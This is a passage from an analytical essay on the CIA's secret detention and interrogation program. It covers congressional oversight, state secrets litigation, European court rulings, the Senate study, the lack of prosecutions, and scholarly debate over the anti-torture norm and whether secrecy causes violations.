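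He also could not tell the rest of his committee, so he could not ask them to vote for a hearing or a subpoena. The Senate has a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but it also begins with a committee vote. Cutting off the money would have required a majority of Congress to vote against a program that most members had never heard of.

He could have revealed the program in a speech on the Senate floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, but the Senate can discipline or expel a member who discloses classified information. The CIA might also have stopped briefing his colleagues. Otherwise, he could only protest in private to the officials who had approved the program.

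After a similarly restricted briefing on secret surveillance by the National Security Agency in July 2003, Rockefeller described the problem in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued.

Private objections from members of Congress occasionally work. In 2004 the Bush administration reportedly scaled back a covert plan to influence Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, objected. But the administration had not yet carried out that plan, whereas the CIA used its interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah before telling any congressional leader about them.

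### The quarrel over what the leaders knew

Pelosi was also one of the first two House members briefed on the techniques, on 4 September 2002. In 2009 she said the CIA had told her it was not using waterboarding, although interrogators had already waterboarded Abu Zubaydah. Porter Goss, the Republican who attended the same briefing and later became CIA director, insisted that the leaders had understood and supported the agency's plan to use the techniques.

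A list of briefings that the CIA compiled in 2009 supported Goss's version. But Leon Panetta, then the agency's director, warned Congress that the list was based on officers' memoranda and recollections and might not be accurate. Graham found a serious error in the list. The CIA had told him that it briefed him on four dates, but he checked the notebooks where he recorded his daily schedule and found that three of those briefings had never taken place, which the agency conceded.

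Pelosi's account doesn't fully clear her either. She acknowledged that an aide told her in early 2003 that the CIA had used waterboarding. The aide had attended a briefing with Jane Harman, who had succeeded Pelosi as the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Harman wrote to the CIA that February to object, asking whether the president had approved the techniques and urging the agency not to destroy its interrogation tapes. The CIA's general counsel replied without answering her question about the president, and the agency destroyed the tapes in 2005.

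Without an agreed record, a leader who had gone along with the program could later claim ignorance, and the CIA could claim that Congress had consented. Hayden implied as much in 2007, when he told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that "This is America's program." Several senators had criticized the program by then, some of them in letters to him.

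### What Congress did once it knew

Congress first responded to Bush's announcement by helping the program survive. At the end of September 2006 it passed the Military Commissions Act, which narrowed the War Crimes Act retroactively and barred foreign prisoners held as enemy combatants from challenging their detention in federal court. Bush said the law would allow the CIA program to continue.

Members of Congress changed course after a year of fuller briefings. House and Senate negotiators amended an intelligence bill to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, which is public. Congress gave the bill final approval in February 2008, Bush vetoed it on 8 March, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Interrogators had last used the CIA's techniques four months before the veto, so the bill would mainly have prevented their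 return.

Wider knowledge of the techniques made it possible for Congress to pass a bill against them, but the president could still veto it, and just over a third of either chamber was enough to sustain the veto.

### How the state secrets privilege ended two lawsuits

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court, and sometimes end a case, on national security grounds. As the ACLU's *El-Masri v. Tenet* explains, the privilege's modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians sued over a military plane crash in Georgia. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report without showing it to a judge. When the government declassified the report decades later, the families found evidence of negligence and little that resembled a military secret.

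Khalid al-Masri, the German citizen whom the CIA wrongly detained in 2004, sued former CIA director George Tenet, three companies and several unnamed people. He alleged that Macedonian officials had handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan for interrogation and eventually released him in Albania. The government ended the case before any defendant had to admit or deny this.

First, Goss, by then the CIA's director, claimed the privilege in a public declaration and gave his reasons in a classified one that only the judges could read. The government then joined the lawsuit and asked the court to dismiss it. The trial judge did so in 2006, reasoning that any admission or denial would reveal how a secret program worked. He held that al-Masri could not litigate the details of his treatment just because the government had acknowledged a program in general terms.

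In March 2007, the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld the dismissal of al-Masri's lawsuit. To win, al-Masri would have had to show what each defendant did, and the court thought this would expose how the CIA organizes, staffs and supervises its operations. The defendants would have needed the same secrets to defend themselves. The judges also refused to let his lawyers see the evidence under security controls. According to Kincaid (2014), in *El Masri v. Tenet*, they acknowledged the "gravity" of denying him access to the courts but considered his case clearly within the narrow class of cases that judges must dismiss.

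El-Masri's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the state secrets privilege. They proposed that when the government withholds evidence, judges could interpret the facts in favor of the person denied it. In its brief opposing the appeal, *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), the Justice Department called this "untenable" because the government would have to reveal its secrets or effectively lose the case. The government does sometimes face that choice in criminal trials, but the department argued that a civil plaintiff, unlike a defendant facing prison, has no right to force it on the government.

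On 9 October 2007, the Supreme Court refused to hear al-Masri's case. The CIA's notice to Congress about its inspector general's investigation of his detention is dated the same day. So the government was discussing his case with legislators in secret while telling the courts that it could neither confirm nor deny his allegations.

The second lawsuit failed on a broader ground. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, under the Alien Tort Statute for allegedly planning the flights that took them to foreign jails and secret prisons. In *Filártiga*, the same law had allowed Paraguayans to sue over torture in an American court. One of the five men, Binyam Mohamed, said that jailers in Morocco cut him with a scalpel and that the CIA later held him in near-permanent darkness in Afghanistan.

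The government again intervened before the defendant answered the complaint, and the trial judge dismissed the case. Three Ninth Circuit judges revived it in 2009, holding that the government could claim the privilege later over particular pieces of evidence. But in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc.* (2010), a larger panel of the court "reluctantly" restored the dismissal by six votes to five. The Obama administration had reviewed its predecessor's claim of privilege under new rules and kept it.

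The majority accepted that the men might be able to argue their case, and Jeppesen to defend itself, without privileged evidence. It still dismissed the suit because the facts were "so infused with state secrets", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that a trial would create an unjustifiable risk of revealing some. Even plaintiffs with enough public evidence could therefore have their case dismissed before trial. Unusually, the judges ordered the government to pay everyone's costs of the appeal, even though the plaintiffs had lost.

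### A secret that everyone knew

Abu Zubaydah's case tested whether the privilege covers facts that are already public. He asked an American court for testimony and documents from James Mitchell and John Jessen, the psychologists who designed the CIA's techniques, for a criminal investigation in Poland. He did not seek damages. The CIA had reportedly held him in Poland from December 2002 to September 2003. The United States had twice refused Polish prosecutors' requests for evidence.

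In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the government could refuse to confirm or deny a CIA prison in Poland even though the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it existed. He reasoned that foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA because they trust it never to confirm their cooperation. Since the psychologists had worked for the CIA, an answer from them would amount to an answer from the agency. Nearly all of Abu Zubaydah's requests to them mentioned Poland, so almost any response would reveal the location.

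Six justices voted to dismiss Abu Zubaydah's request for information, and three would have let some form of it continue. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the location of the CIA site was privileged but thought a judge could separate it from information about what interrogators had done to him, according to Howe's *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued that nothing secret remained to protect and that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. He warned judges against being "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Splinters Over State Secrets Privilege*.

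The concern about foreign partners is serious, because an intelligence service that expects the CIA to expose it has good reason to withhold help. But Abu Zubaydah's side pointed out in Just Security's *The Supreme Court Calls Torture What It Is* that the Polish prosecutor already knew where the prison was and when it had operated. He needed to know what had happened inside. Kagan's solution would have addressed that need without making the CIA confirm the location. Breyer left open whether a differently worded request could succeed, according to Law & Crime's *Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor Dissent Together*.

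At least one lawsuit got past the privilege. Two former prisoners and the family of Gul Rahman, who died at COBALT, sued Mitchell and Jessen in 2015, after the Senate committee had published its summary. Both psychologists gave sworn pretrial testimony, and the parties settled in 2017, shortly before a jury was due to hear the case. ACLU's *Supreme Court Allows U.S. Government to Hide Details of U.S. Torture* cites their testimony as proof that the men could describe the prisoners' treatment without revealing a legitimate secret. The lawsuit depended heavily on earlier disclosure, because the plaintiffs could build their case on facts the government had declassified.

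### Secret methods, lawful or not

People who cannot sue for damages can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Act lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects, and the National Security Act protects "intelligence sources and methods". In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court interpreted that phrase very broadly. The requesters wanted to know which researchers and institutions had taken part in MKULTRA, a CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s that included giving drugs to people without their knowledge. The Court let the agency withhold the names of those it counted as intelligence sources.

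The American Civil Liberties Union later asked for CIA records about waterboarding. It argued that a practice the president had since banned as unlawful could not be one of the "methods" Congress meant to protect. In *ACLU v. Department of Justice* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument. The court found no exception for illegal methods in the statute and thought a records dispute was the wrong place to decide whether a method was legal.

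Condon argues that such rulings let a shallow secret protect illegal conduct as well as a deep one does. The timing of the CIA cases supports her argument. The president had already publicly acknowledged the program when appeals courts ruled against al-Masri in 2007, the Jeppesen plaintiffs in 2010 and the ACLU in 2012. By then the public knew enough to ask the right questions, but judges would not make the government answer them.

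She proposes that judges normally order disclosure when a court has already found the hidden conduct illegal, with an exception for the most pressing security needs. When illegality is only alleged, the case for disclosure should be stronger the more plausible the allegation is.

The government can reply that revealing an unlawful operation may be just as dangerous as revealing a lawful one. An informant can face the same reprisals even if the officer who recruited him broke the law. This danger is a good reason to black out his name, but a weaker reason to hide what interrogators did to a prisoner with a technique the president has publicly abandoned. The rule against classifying information to conceal violations of law does not help much here, because it depends on the official's purpose. An official who sincerely wants to protect a foreign partner can hide a crime without breaking the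 rule.

In September 2007, the Justice Department also argued in al-Masri's case that the privilege does not leave the executive unchecked, because Congress still oversees it. Five months earlier, Hayden had given the Senate committee inaccurate testimony about the same program. Courts that defer to the executive because Congress oversees it need some reason to think that Congress is getting accurate information.

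Condon's comparison may still understate the effect of a public announcement. Once the program was a shallow secret, Congress could debate the techniques and vote to ban them, and Red Cross delegates could question prisoners whom the CIA had hidden for years.

### The Red Cross and the host governments

The CIA avoided visits by the International Committee of the Red Cross from the start. The Red Cross normally reports what it finds in a prison confidentially to the government in charge, so a visit need not have exposed the program to the public. But it would have brought in outsiders who knew the law and had no stake in the program's success. In 2004, the CIA urged one host country not to allow a visit while the State Department was telling the Red Cross that it supported access to all detainees, the Center for Public Integrity reports.

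Red Cross delegates finally met fourteen of the prisoners after the CIA transferred them to Guantánamo in September 2006. In a confidential report in February 2007, they described the prisoners' treatment as torture. The CIA's acting general counsel had commented after a meeting with the Red Cross that its account "actually does not sound that far removed from the reality". Hayden nevertheless told the Senate committee that the report contained many false allegations of abuse.

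Host governments had less reason to complain. Their political leaders generally knew about the prisons, although the CIA did not tell two US secretaries of state where the prisons were. The agency paid foreign officials millions of dollars in cash to accept sites or to increase their support for existing ones. Headquarters encouraged CIA stations to draw up "wish lists" of proposed assistance and to "think big". Even so, the CIA never used two of the facilities it built, partly because of political concerns in the host countries. Some hosts later stopped cooperating, but at the outset an official who had accepted the arrangement would have implicated himself by exposing it.

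### The European judgments

The European Court of Human Rights can rule against European states that helped the CIA, but it has no authority over the United States. Al-Masri took his complaint there after the American courts dismissed his case. In December 2012 the court unanimously accepted his account and held Macedonia responsible for his torture, including what a CIA team did to him at Skopje airport.

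| Country | What the court found it had allowed | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Macedonia | Al-Masri's detention in a Skopje hotel and transfer to the CIA, January 2004 | December 2012 |
| Poland | A CIA prison from December 2002 to September 2003 | July 2014 |
| Romania | A CIA prison from September 2003 to November 2005 | May 2018 |
| Lithuania | A CIA prison from February 2005 to March 2006 | May 2018 |

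The cases against the three countries with CIA prisons concerned Abu Zubaydah and 'Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The court held that the governments had known enough about the CIA's activities to share responsibility for the men's secret detention and abuse, and had failed to investigate properly. It also found that Poland and Romania had let the CIA take al-Nashiri out of their territory despite the risk that an American court would sentence him to death. In each case the court awarded the prisoner 100,000 euros.

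The governments denied the allegations or withheld evidence, so the judges relied on flight records, European inquiries, the leaked Red Cross report and released CIA documents. By 2018 they also had the Senate summary. When Poland would not hand over evidence the court had requested, the judges drew inferences against it. Al-Masri's lawyers had proposed a similar approach to the US Supreme Court, and the Justice Department had called it untenable.

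The comparison with the American cases is imperfect, because the court had to establish only what Macedonia had done and allowed, while al-Masri's suit against Tenet required proof of one official's personal role inside the CIA. Still, the European rulings show that judges could reach findings about the program without the CIA's cooperation, though they did so eight to thirteen years after the events, long after the prisons had closed.

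## What ended the program, and did exposure restore the norm?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its nineteenth finding that the CIA program had effectively ended by 2006 because of leaks to the press, shrinking cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns. The committee's study, which it only voted to begin in 2009, came too late to stop the program. So did the European Court of Human Rights' ruling for Khalid al-Masri in December 2012, when the CIA had held no prisoners for more than four years.

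### Losing the host countries

In late 2002 a major American newspaper learned which country housed the CIA's first secret prison, where Abu Zubaydah was held. CIA officials and Vice President Cheney urged the newspaper not to publish, and it never named the country, but the CIA closed the prison because the newspaper knew where it was. The political scientist Vincent Keating, in *CIA Black Sites and the Anti-Torture Norm*, places the prison in Thailand and notes that it would have closed much earlier if the CIA's station chief had not kept pleading with the Thai government.

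In 2004 another host country asked the CIA to remove all its prisoners after some reported hearing cries of pain from others in the same building. When the CIA later raised the mistreatment, local officials thought its officers "querulous and unappreciative", according to Keating. The prisoners left in 2005. The CIA also moved prisoners out of a site at Guantánamo Bay in 2004 because the Supreme Court had agreed to consider whether people held there could go to court.

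On 2 November 2005 Dana Priest reported in the Washington Post that the CIA had run secret prisons in eight countries at various times, including several democracies in Eastern Europe. The paper did not name the European countries, at the request of American officials. Keating writes that several hosts still ordered the CIA out at once, and that the agency struggled to find replacements. The European Court of Human Rights later dated the Romanian prison's closure to the same month. A CIA cable warned of "considerable ramifications" for relations with one country "if another shoe were to drop".

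Another host country refused to admit a seriously ill prisoner to a local hospital, which contributed to the closing of the CIA prison there. By March 2006 the program was operating in only one country, and the Defense Department still would not take the CIA's prisoners. Talking points for Porter Goss, then the CIA's director, included a warning that the program could collapse unless the administration decided what to do with the prisoners.

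The Post's story explains the closing of prisons better than it explains the fall in new prisoners. The CIA had detained at least 113 people through 2004. It took in four more in 2005, one in 2006 and one in 2007, so the steep drop came before the story ran in November 2005. The inspector general's review and the photographs from Abu Ghraib, which both reached officials in spring 2004, may have made the agency more cautious. It may also have been catching fewer suspects, or hesitating to take prisoners it had nowhere to put. The totals alone don't show which of these reasons mattered.

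### The law catches up, partly

Congress had also begun to act before the Post's story appeared. On 5 October 2005 the Senate voted 90 to 9 for an amendment by John McCain, who had survived torture as a prisoner in North Vietnam. It banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere. The amendment became law on 30 December as part of the Detainee Treatment Act, and the CIA suspended its techniques. But the act limited only the military to the methods in the Army Field Manual, and it defined cruel treatment by the same constitutional standard that Steven Bradbury had already interpreted in the CIA's favor.

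In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, was challenging his trial before a military commission at Guantánamo. Lawsuits about the CIA program itself kept failing on grounds of secrecy, but Hamdan's detention was public, so his lawyers did not have to prove anything about a secret prison. The ruling also applied to the CIA's hidden prisoners, and violating the protections was a federal crime at the time. This put the program in legal danger, and the CIA suspended its techniques again.

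President Bush announced the program that September and sent fourteen prisoners to Guantánamo, but the program survived. Congress narrowed the War Crimes Act within weeks, and in July 2007 Bush signed an executive order declaring that the program could meet the Geneva standard. The CIA then used its techniques on one more man, Muhammad Rahim, repeatedly depriving him of sleep. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, his interrogation produced no intelligence reports. The CIA last used the techniques on 8 November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008. Leaks and legal defeats had left the program small and hard to run, but two years after the Post exposed it, the president could still revive it for a single prisoner.

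### Why earlier reports changed so little

Newspapers had published a good deal about American interrogation long before 2005. On 26 December 2002, Priest and Barton Gellman reported on the Post's front page that the government was using "stress and duress" on suspects in secret facilities overseas. An official who had supervised captures told them that anyone who never violated a suspect's human rights probably wasn't doing the job.

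That story had little effect, and Stampnitzky tries to explain why in *Truth and consequences?* (2020). She separates exposure, the release of information, from revelation, the shared recognition that something significant has become known. She traced this difference through coverage of interrogation in the Post and the New York Times from September 2001 to April 2004. Officials repeatedly admitted particular methods, such as sleep deprivation and withholding painkillers, while denying that they used torture. In April 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promised that "proper people who know how to do these things" would question Abu Zubaydah.

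Commentators were meanwhile debating whether the United States *should* torture, usually by imagining a captive who knew where a bomb was about to go off. They mostly wrote as though American torture had not already begun. Both discussions assumed that American interrogators would be controlled and professional. Stampnitzky argues that the Abu Ghraib photographs mattered because they destroyed that assumption by showing grinning soldiers humiliating naked prisoners. She points out that earlier pictures had not had the same effect, though the press had reported in May 2003 on a British soldier's photographs that appeared to show an Iraqi being tortured.

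Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case and two newspapers, and it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance because we mostly recognize a revelation by the reaction to it. It also concerns what Americans collectively understood, whereas the 2005 story did its immediate damage through foreign governments. A minister in Bucharest could want the CIA gone because he worried about his own voters, prosecutors and courts, even if his understanding of torture had not changed. Abu Ghraib had probably increased that worry, which may be one reason Priest's second story had effects that her first did not.

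Stampnitzky also denies that revelation automatically leads to accountability, by which she means a state bringing its conduct back into line with its stated values. After Abu Ghraib, the Bush administration condemned the soldiers, released some of its legal memoranda and defended "harsh interrogation" as something different. In 2006, Bush said on television that the CIA's methods were safe, lawful and necessary. The debate shifted from whether the government tortured prisoners to whether what it did counted as torture.

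### How the Senate got its record

By the time the Senate committee finished its study, the public had already read the main legal opinions, much of the inspector general's review and the Red Cross's leaked interviews with prisoners. The committee added a count of the prisoners and a systematic comparison of the CIA's statements with its own files. Keating's research on the host countries, for example, would have been much harder without the study.

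The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation began as an inquiry into the destroyed interrogation tapes and came to depend on computers in a building the CIA controlled. Udall (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, told the Senate that the agency spent millions of dollars on contractors who read every document more than once before the committee's staff could see it. The CIA twice removed documents from the committee's database in 2010, nearly a thousand in all, and said the White House had told it to.

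The conflict over the Panetta Review, the CIA's earlier study of the program, was worse. Udall asked for a complete copy at a hearing in December 2013. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how its staff had obtained drafts of the review. When Senator Dianne Feinstein described the search in a speech that March, CIA director John Brennan called the idea that his agency had hacked the Senate "beyond the scope of reason".

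The CIA's inspector general reported in July that agency employees had improperly entered the committee's computers, and that some of them had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned. He found no basis for the agency's request that the Justice Department investigate the Senate staff. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, but nobody was prosecuted or disciplined. A review board Brennan had appointed concluded in January 2015 that the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the shared network. That may be a fair reason not to punish a technician, but it does not explain Brennan's denial.

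Udall's speech is also the fullest public description of the Panetta Review. He said that the review had identified dozens of documents containing inaccurate claims used to justify the techniques. According to Udall, it also found that interrogators had tortured some people to confirm that those people knew nothing important, without any basis for thinking they did. The CIA has described the review as a set of incomplete drafts.

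The finished summary came out eight months after the committee voted in April 2014 to seek its release. In August, the CIA returned a version so heavily blacked out that it and the committee had more than 400 disagreements to resolve. The program had ended years earlier and the public knew about it, but the CIA still controlled the evidence and the building that held it, and made the first decisions about what readers could see.

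### Reforms without punishment

On his second full day in office, 22 January 2009, President Obama signed Executive Order 13491. It limited all interrogations to the methods in the Army Field Manual and allowed the CIA to hold people only on a "short-term, transitory basis". In her foreword to the study, Feinstein warned that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen" and asked Congress to make its limits law.

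Congress did so in part. In June 2015, six months after the summary appeared, the Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment by McCain and Feinstein, and Obama signed it that November as part of the annual defense bill. It makes the Army Field Manual binding on the whole government apart from law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. It also bars the manual from including the use or threat of force, and requires the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to prisoners taken in armed conflict. The law left out the order's ban on longer CIA detention. The study helped the bill's supporters, but so did a president who agreed with them. Congress had passed a similar limit in 2008 but could not override Bush's veto.

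The government did much less about the people who had run the program. The Convention against Torture requires states to investigate torture and to refer suspects for prosecution. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the Justice Department's legal advice. This ruled out prosecution for the approved techniques before the investigation had properly begun. Federal prosecutor John Durham then examined the treatment of 101 detainees and opened full criminal investigations into only two deaths, one of them Gul Rahman's. The department closed both in August 2012 without charges, saying it did not have enough admissible evidence for a conviction.

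Congress had also made prosecution harder. The Detainee Treatment Act gave interrogators a defense if they did not know, and a reasonable person would not have known, that their conduct was unlawful. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, call this retroactive immunity, which slightly overstates it because a court could still have rejected the defense. No interrogator in the program ever had to argue it. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had publicly confirmed the waterboarding of Abu Zubaydah, went to prison for giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague. In 2018 the Senate confirmed Gina Haspel as director of the CIA, although she had overseen a secret prison and helped get the tapes destroyed.

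Foreign courts went somewhat further. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in Milan. The CIA had flown him to Egypt, where he was tortured. In 2020 the International Criminal Court authorized an investigation that could have covered CIA prisons in Afghanistan, but its prosecutor set the American part aside the following year. The US government imposed sanctions in 2025 on three of the court's judges for authorizing the investigation.

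The program has also damaged the government's cases. In April 2025 a military judge at Guantánamo excluded a confession that Ammar al-Baluchi, who is accused of helping the September 11 hijackers, had given to FBI agents after leaving CIA custody. The judge found that the earlier torture had tainted it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out a plea agreement that would have spared Khalid Sheikh Mohammed a trial and a possible death sentence. More than two decades after his capture, no court had convicted him of the attacks. The harm is serious, but it falls on prosecutors, victims' families and prisoners awaiting trial, and hardly at all on the officials who approved the techniques.

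The public has still not seen the full study. Feinstein chose not to seek its declassification in 2014, because reviewing more than 6,000 pages would have delayed the summary. In January 2015 the committee's Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked agencies to return their copies, and several did in 2017. Obama had placed one copy among his presidential papers, which protects it from destruction but does not make it public. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the study belongs to Congress and so falls outside the Freedom of Information Act. A journalist who had sued the Senate committee for the text also lost on appeal in 2024.

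### Did the norm weaken abroad?

Political scientists disagree about how all this affected the prohibition. In 2009 Ryder McKeown argued that the norm was regressing and described a "slow death". *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch, 2023) quotes him as calling the prohibition "a norm that accepts no deviations". His worry follows from that description, because a ban that allows no exceptions loses its defining feature once a powerful state claims one.

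Keating reads the same events more hopefully. Earlier scholars had focused on the fact that dozens of governments helped the CIA, while he used the Senate study to examine how the agency got that help. Even in the fearful months after September 2001, CIA lawyers were warning that officers might face prosecution in some countries, and officials needed repeated appeals and tens of millions of dollars to keep host governments cooperating. If the norm had been dead, the CIA should have been able to keep their cooperation without so much effort and expense.

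Keating's evidence shows that something made torture harder to carry out, but does not establish as clearly what it was. He admits that he cannot separate governments that thought the program was wrong from governments that feared being caught. A host government might also complain to get more in return for its cooperation. The program's secrecy is also ambiguous. It suggests that the rule against torture still has force in public, because officials who hide torture acknowledge that others will condemn it. But if the rule mainly leads governments to hide torture, it does little to protect detainees.

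Schmidt and Sikkink examined the question more broadly. They argue that the United States covertly attacked the rule by claiming exceptions to a prohibition that has none, rather than merely disputing how the rule applied to terrorists. They then looked for damage to the rule in four places.

| What they examined | Evidence | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the norm | Treaty ratifications and reservations | More than 40 countries joined the Convention after 2000 and none left, though ten of the newcomers opted out of scrutiny by its committee |
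| Other states' reactions | A leaked archive of 251,287 US diplomatic cables | Close allies objected, often privately, and no government praised torture |
| Compliance | Torture scores for 202 countries, 1981–2011 | Little change worldwide after 2000, but worse scores among states that had actively helped the CIA |
| Implementation | Monitoring bodies and open invitations to UN investigators | Continued growth, with invitations rising from 32 countries in 2001 to 94 in 2011 |

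Compliance with the norm against torture worsened in some of the states that had helped the CIA. Schmidt and Sikkink compared forty states that had captured, held or tortured prisoners for the agency with the rest of the world. The two groups' average torture scores did not differ significantly before 2001, but afterwards the forty did worse. The democracies among them did not deteriorate, so the change came from states with weaker courts and elections. The Gambia had let the CIA take two men in 2002. After an alleged coup attempt in 2006, its government held at least 28 people incommunicado and tortured some of them. The speaker of its parliament defended this to an American official by pointing to Guantánamo.

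The change may have had causes other than helping the CIA. Schmidt and Sikkink consider whether publicity led monitors to report more abuse, but they doubt it. The big European inquiry of 2007 named European states, but the jump in scores around that time came almost entirely from countries outside Europe. Insurgency is harder to dismiss as a cause. The CIA wanted partners in places with active insurgencies, which lead to torture with or without American encouragement. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, which began using secret detention after working with the CIA, were all caught up in the fighting in and around Somalia. Similar averages before 2001 do not rule out this explanation, because the threats changed afterwards.

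Schmidt and Sikkink have firmer evidence on why some governments resisted. Dutch leaders delayed sending special forces to Afghanistan for about two and a half years, partly because they feared that prisoners taken by Dutch troops might end up at Guantánamo. Britain began requiring permission for American intelligence flights through its territory. An Irish official warned that his government might be breaking the torture treaties if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. These officials expected that a court or voters might hold them responsible. That expectation seems to have mattered more than whether a country had signed the treaty, since many states that tortured had signed it too.

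Lesch adds that violations can strengthen a norm's wording, because an institution that labels a practice a breach has to say what the rule means. European bodies that judged Greece and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s produced much of the definition that the Convention later adopted. After disputes with Israel and the United States over interrogation, the UN Committee against Torture issued a general comment in 2008 reaffirming that the ban has no exceptions. But an institution can judge only the practices it has heard of, and the committee criticized American secret detention in May 2006, six months after the Post's story.

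### The norm at home

The evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Paul Gronke and colleagues reviewed American polls from 2001 to 2009 and found no majority in favor of torture until about six months after Obama had banned the techniques. Keating cites a Washington Post and ABC News poll taken just after the Senate summary appeared in December 2014. It found that 58 percent of Americans thought torture of suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified, and 59 percent supported the CIA's methods. Fifty-three percent believed the methods had produced information the agency could not have got any other way, a claim the committee had spent five years disputing.

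The poll does not prove that the study changed anyone's mind in either direction. Many respondents had probably formed their views years before, and the committee's party-line split made its findings easy to dismiss. Still, the poll gives little support to the expectation that the facts alone would restore the norm. Keating, who is optimistic about the norm internationally, concedes that it weakened in American politics.

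Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". Early in his first term, his staff drafted an order to reconsider secret CIA prisons, but he never issued it. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute this mainly to opposition from the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment, including Defense Secretary James Mattis. The 2015 statute was also an obstacle, because he would have needed Congress to change it or a lawyer willing to argue that it didn't apply. Schmidt and Sikkink still think the lack of any punishment has weakened the norm, because officials considering torture again have seen that their predecessors faced no legal penalty.

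## Does secrecy cause violations, or only hide them?

The CIA program was both secret and illegal, but this does not show that secrecy caused the illegality. Officials who mean to break a rule have a reason to hide it, so secrecy and illegality would go together even if secrecy had no effect on anyone's conduct. People who blame secrecy may also be making different claims. Secrecy might lead officials to start a practice they would otherwise have avoided, let them carry it out on a larger scale or for longer, or delay the correction of their mistakes. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

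### Explanations that do not need secrecy

Fear is the simplest alternative to secrecy as an explanation for the violations, but it does not explain why the CIA and the FBI acted differently. After September 11, officials expected a second attack and expected to be blamed for it. The FBI feared the same attack, yet it kept its agents out of coercive questioning while the CIA went ahead. Fear also explains the program's beginning better than its last years, since the CIA was still depriving a man of sleep in November 2007.

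d'Ambruoso (2016), in *The Persistence of Torture*, compares American torture in the Philippines, in the Cold War and after 2001. He accepts that desperation played some part after 2001, but points out that the program's architects did not act like people searching for whatever worked. They did not compare techniques by their results or seek out the most experienced interrogators. They worried about whether the methods were legal and assumed that they were effective. In the Philippines, some of the worst American conduct came after mid-1901, when the war was almost won.

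Leaders' preferences explain the violations better than secrecy does. D'Ambruoso finds that within days of the September 11 attacks, the president and vice president were determined to free their agencies from restrictions. He thinks the prohibition on torture made it attractive to some officials, who believed that cheats win in international politics and so took a ban as a sign that the forbidden method worked. On his account, the administration chose the CIA to get around ordinary standards, not for any record in interrogation. Leaders could want to escape restrictions and use forbidden methods without caring whether this stayed secret, although an agency built for secret work was a natural choice.

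In *How Norms Die*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz (2014) partly blames democracy for the death of norms. He describes a norm dying in stages. Officials begin to discuss options that nobody would previously have raised. They weigh the rule, which they once treated as absolute, against its disadvantages. They come to see the rule and its enforcement as obstacles, and eventually they stop mentioning it. In the case of torture, he thinks a "utilitarianism of fear" drove this process. Officials weighed the American lives each option might save against the foreign lives it might take, and treated values such as dignity and honor as irrelevant. Professional interrogators and many military lawyers still held to the norm, but civilian leaders who answered to frightened voters overrode them.

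The polls Kutz cites do not suggest that voters demanded the program. In November 2001, 66 percent of Americans polled said they could not imagine any situation in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. By 2011, 53 percent supported it at least occasionally. The polls asked different questions, but the shift came mostly after the program had begun. Leaders could still have feared that voters would punish them for another attack, even if those voters didn't want torture. Kutz also worries that officials can sideline professionals through "bureaucratic maneuvering". He doesn't present secrecy as a cause, but compartment rules made that maneuvering much easier at the CIA.

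Weak law is the remaining possible explanation. D'Ambruoso argues that the norm against torture is too vague, since nobody can say exactly how many hours of forced standing amount to torture. He thinks European governments have a better recent record partly because they regulate such borderline treatment. Kutz rejects a related possibility, that the ban always had an unspoken exception for emergencies, because the military and the FBI had trained their staff to treat the ban as absolute.

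The torture statute was vague enough for the Office of Legal Counsel to read it loosely. But military lawyers who saw similar reasoning in 2003 thought the same statute made some of the proposed techniques crimes. A vague rule restrains officials less when only people who favor a loose reading get to interpret it, so it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of weak law.

### Violations in the open

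American soldiers in the Philippines used the "water cure" decades before the United States had a modern classification system. Officers condoned it and sometimes taught it. Soldiers described it in letters home, and the Senate held hearings in 1902. D'Ambruoso finds some evidence that officials delayed harsher measures until after the presidential election of 1900, so voters' scrutiny may have changed when the abuse got worse without preventing it.

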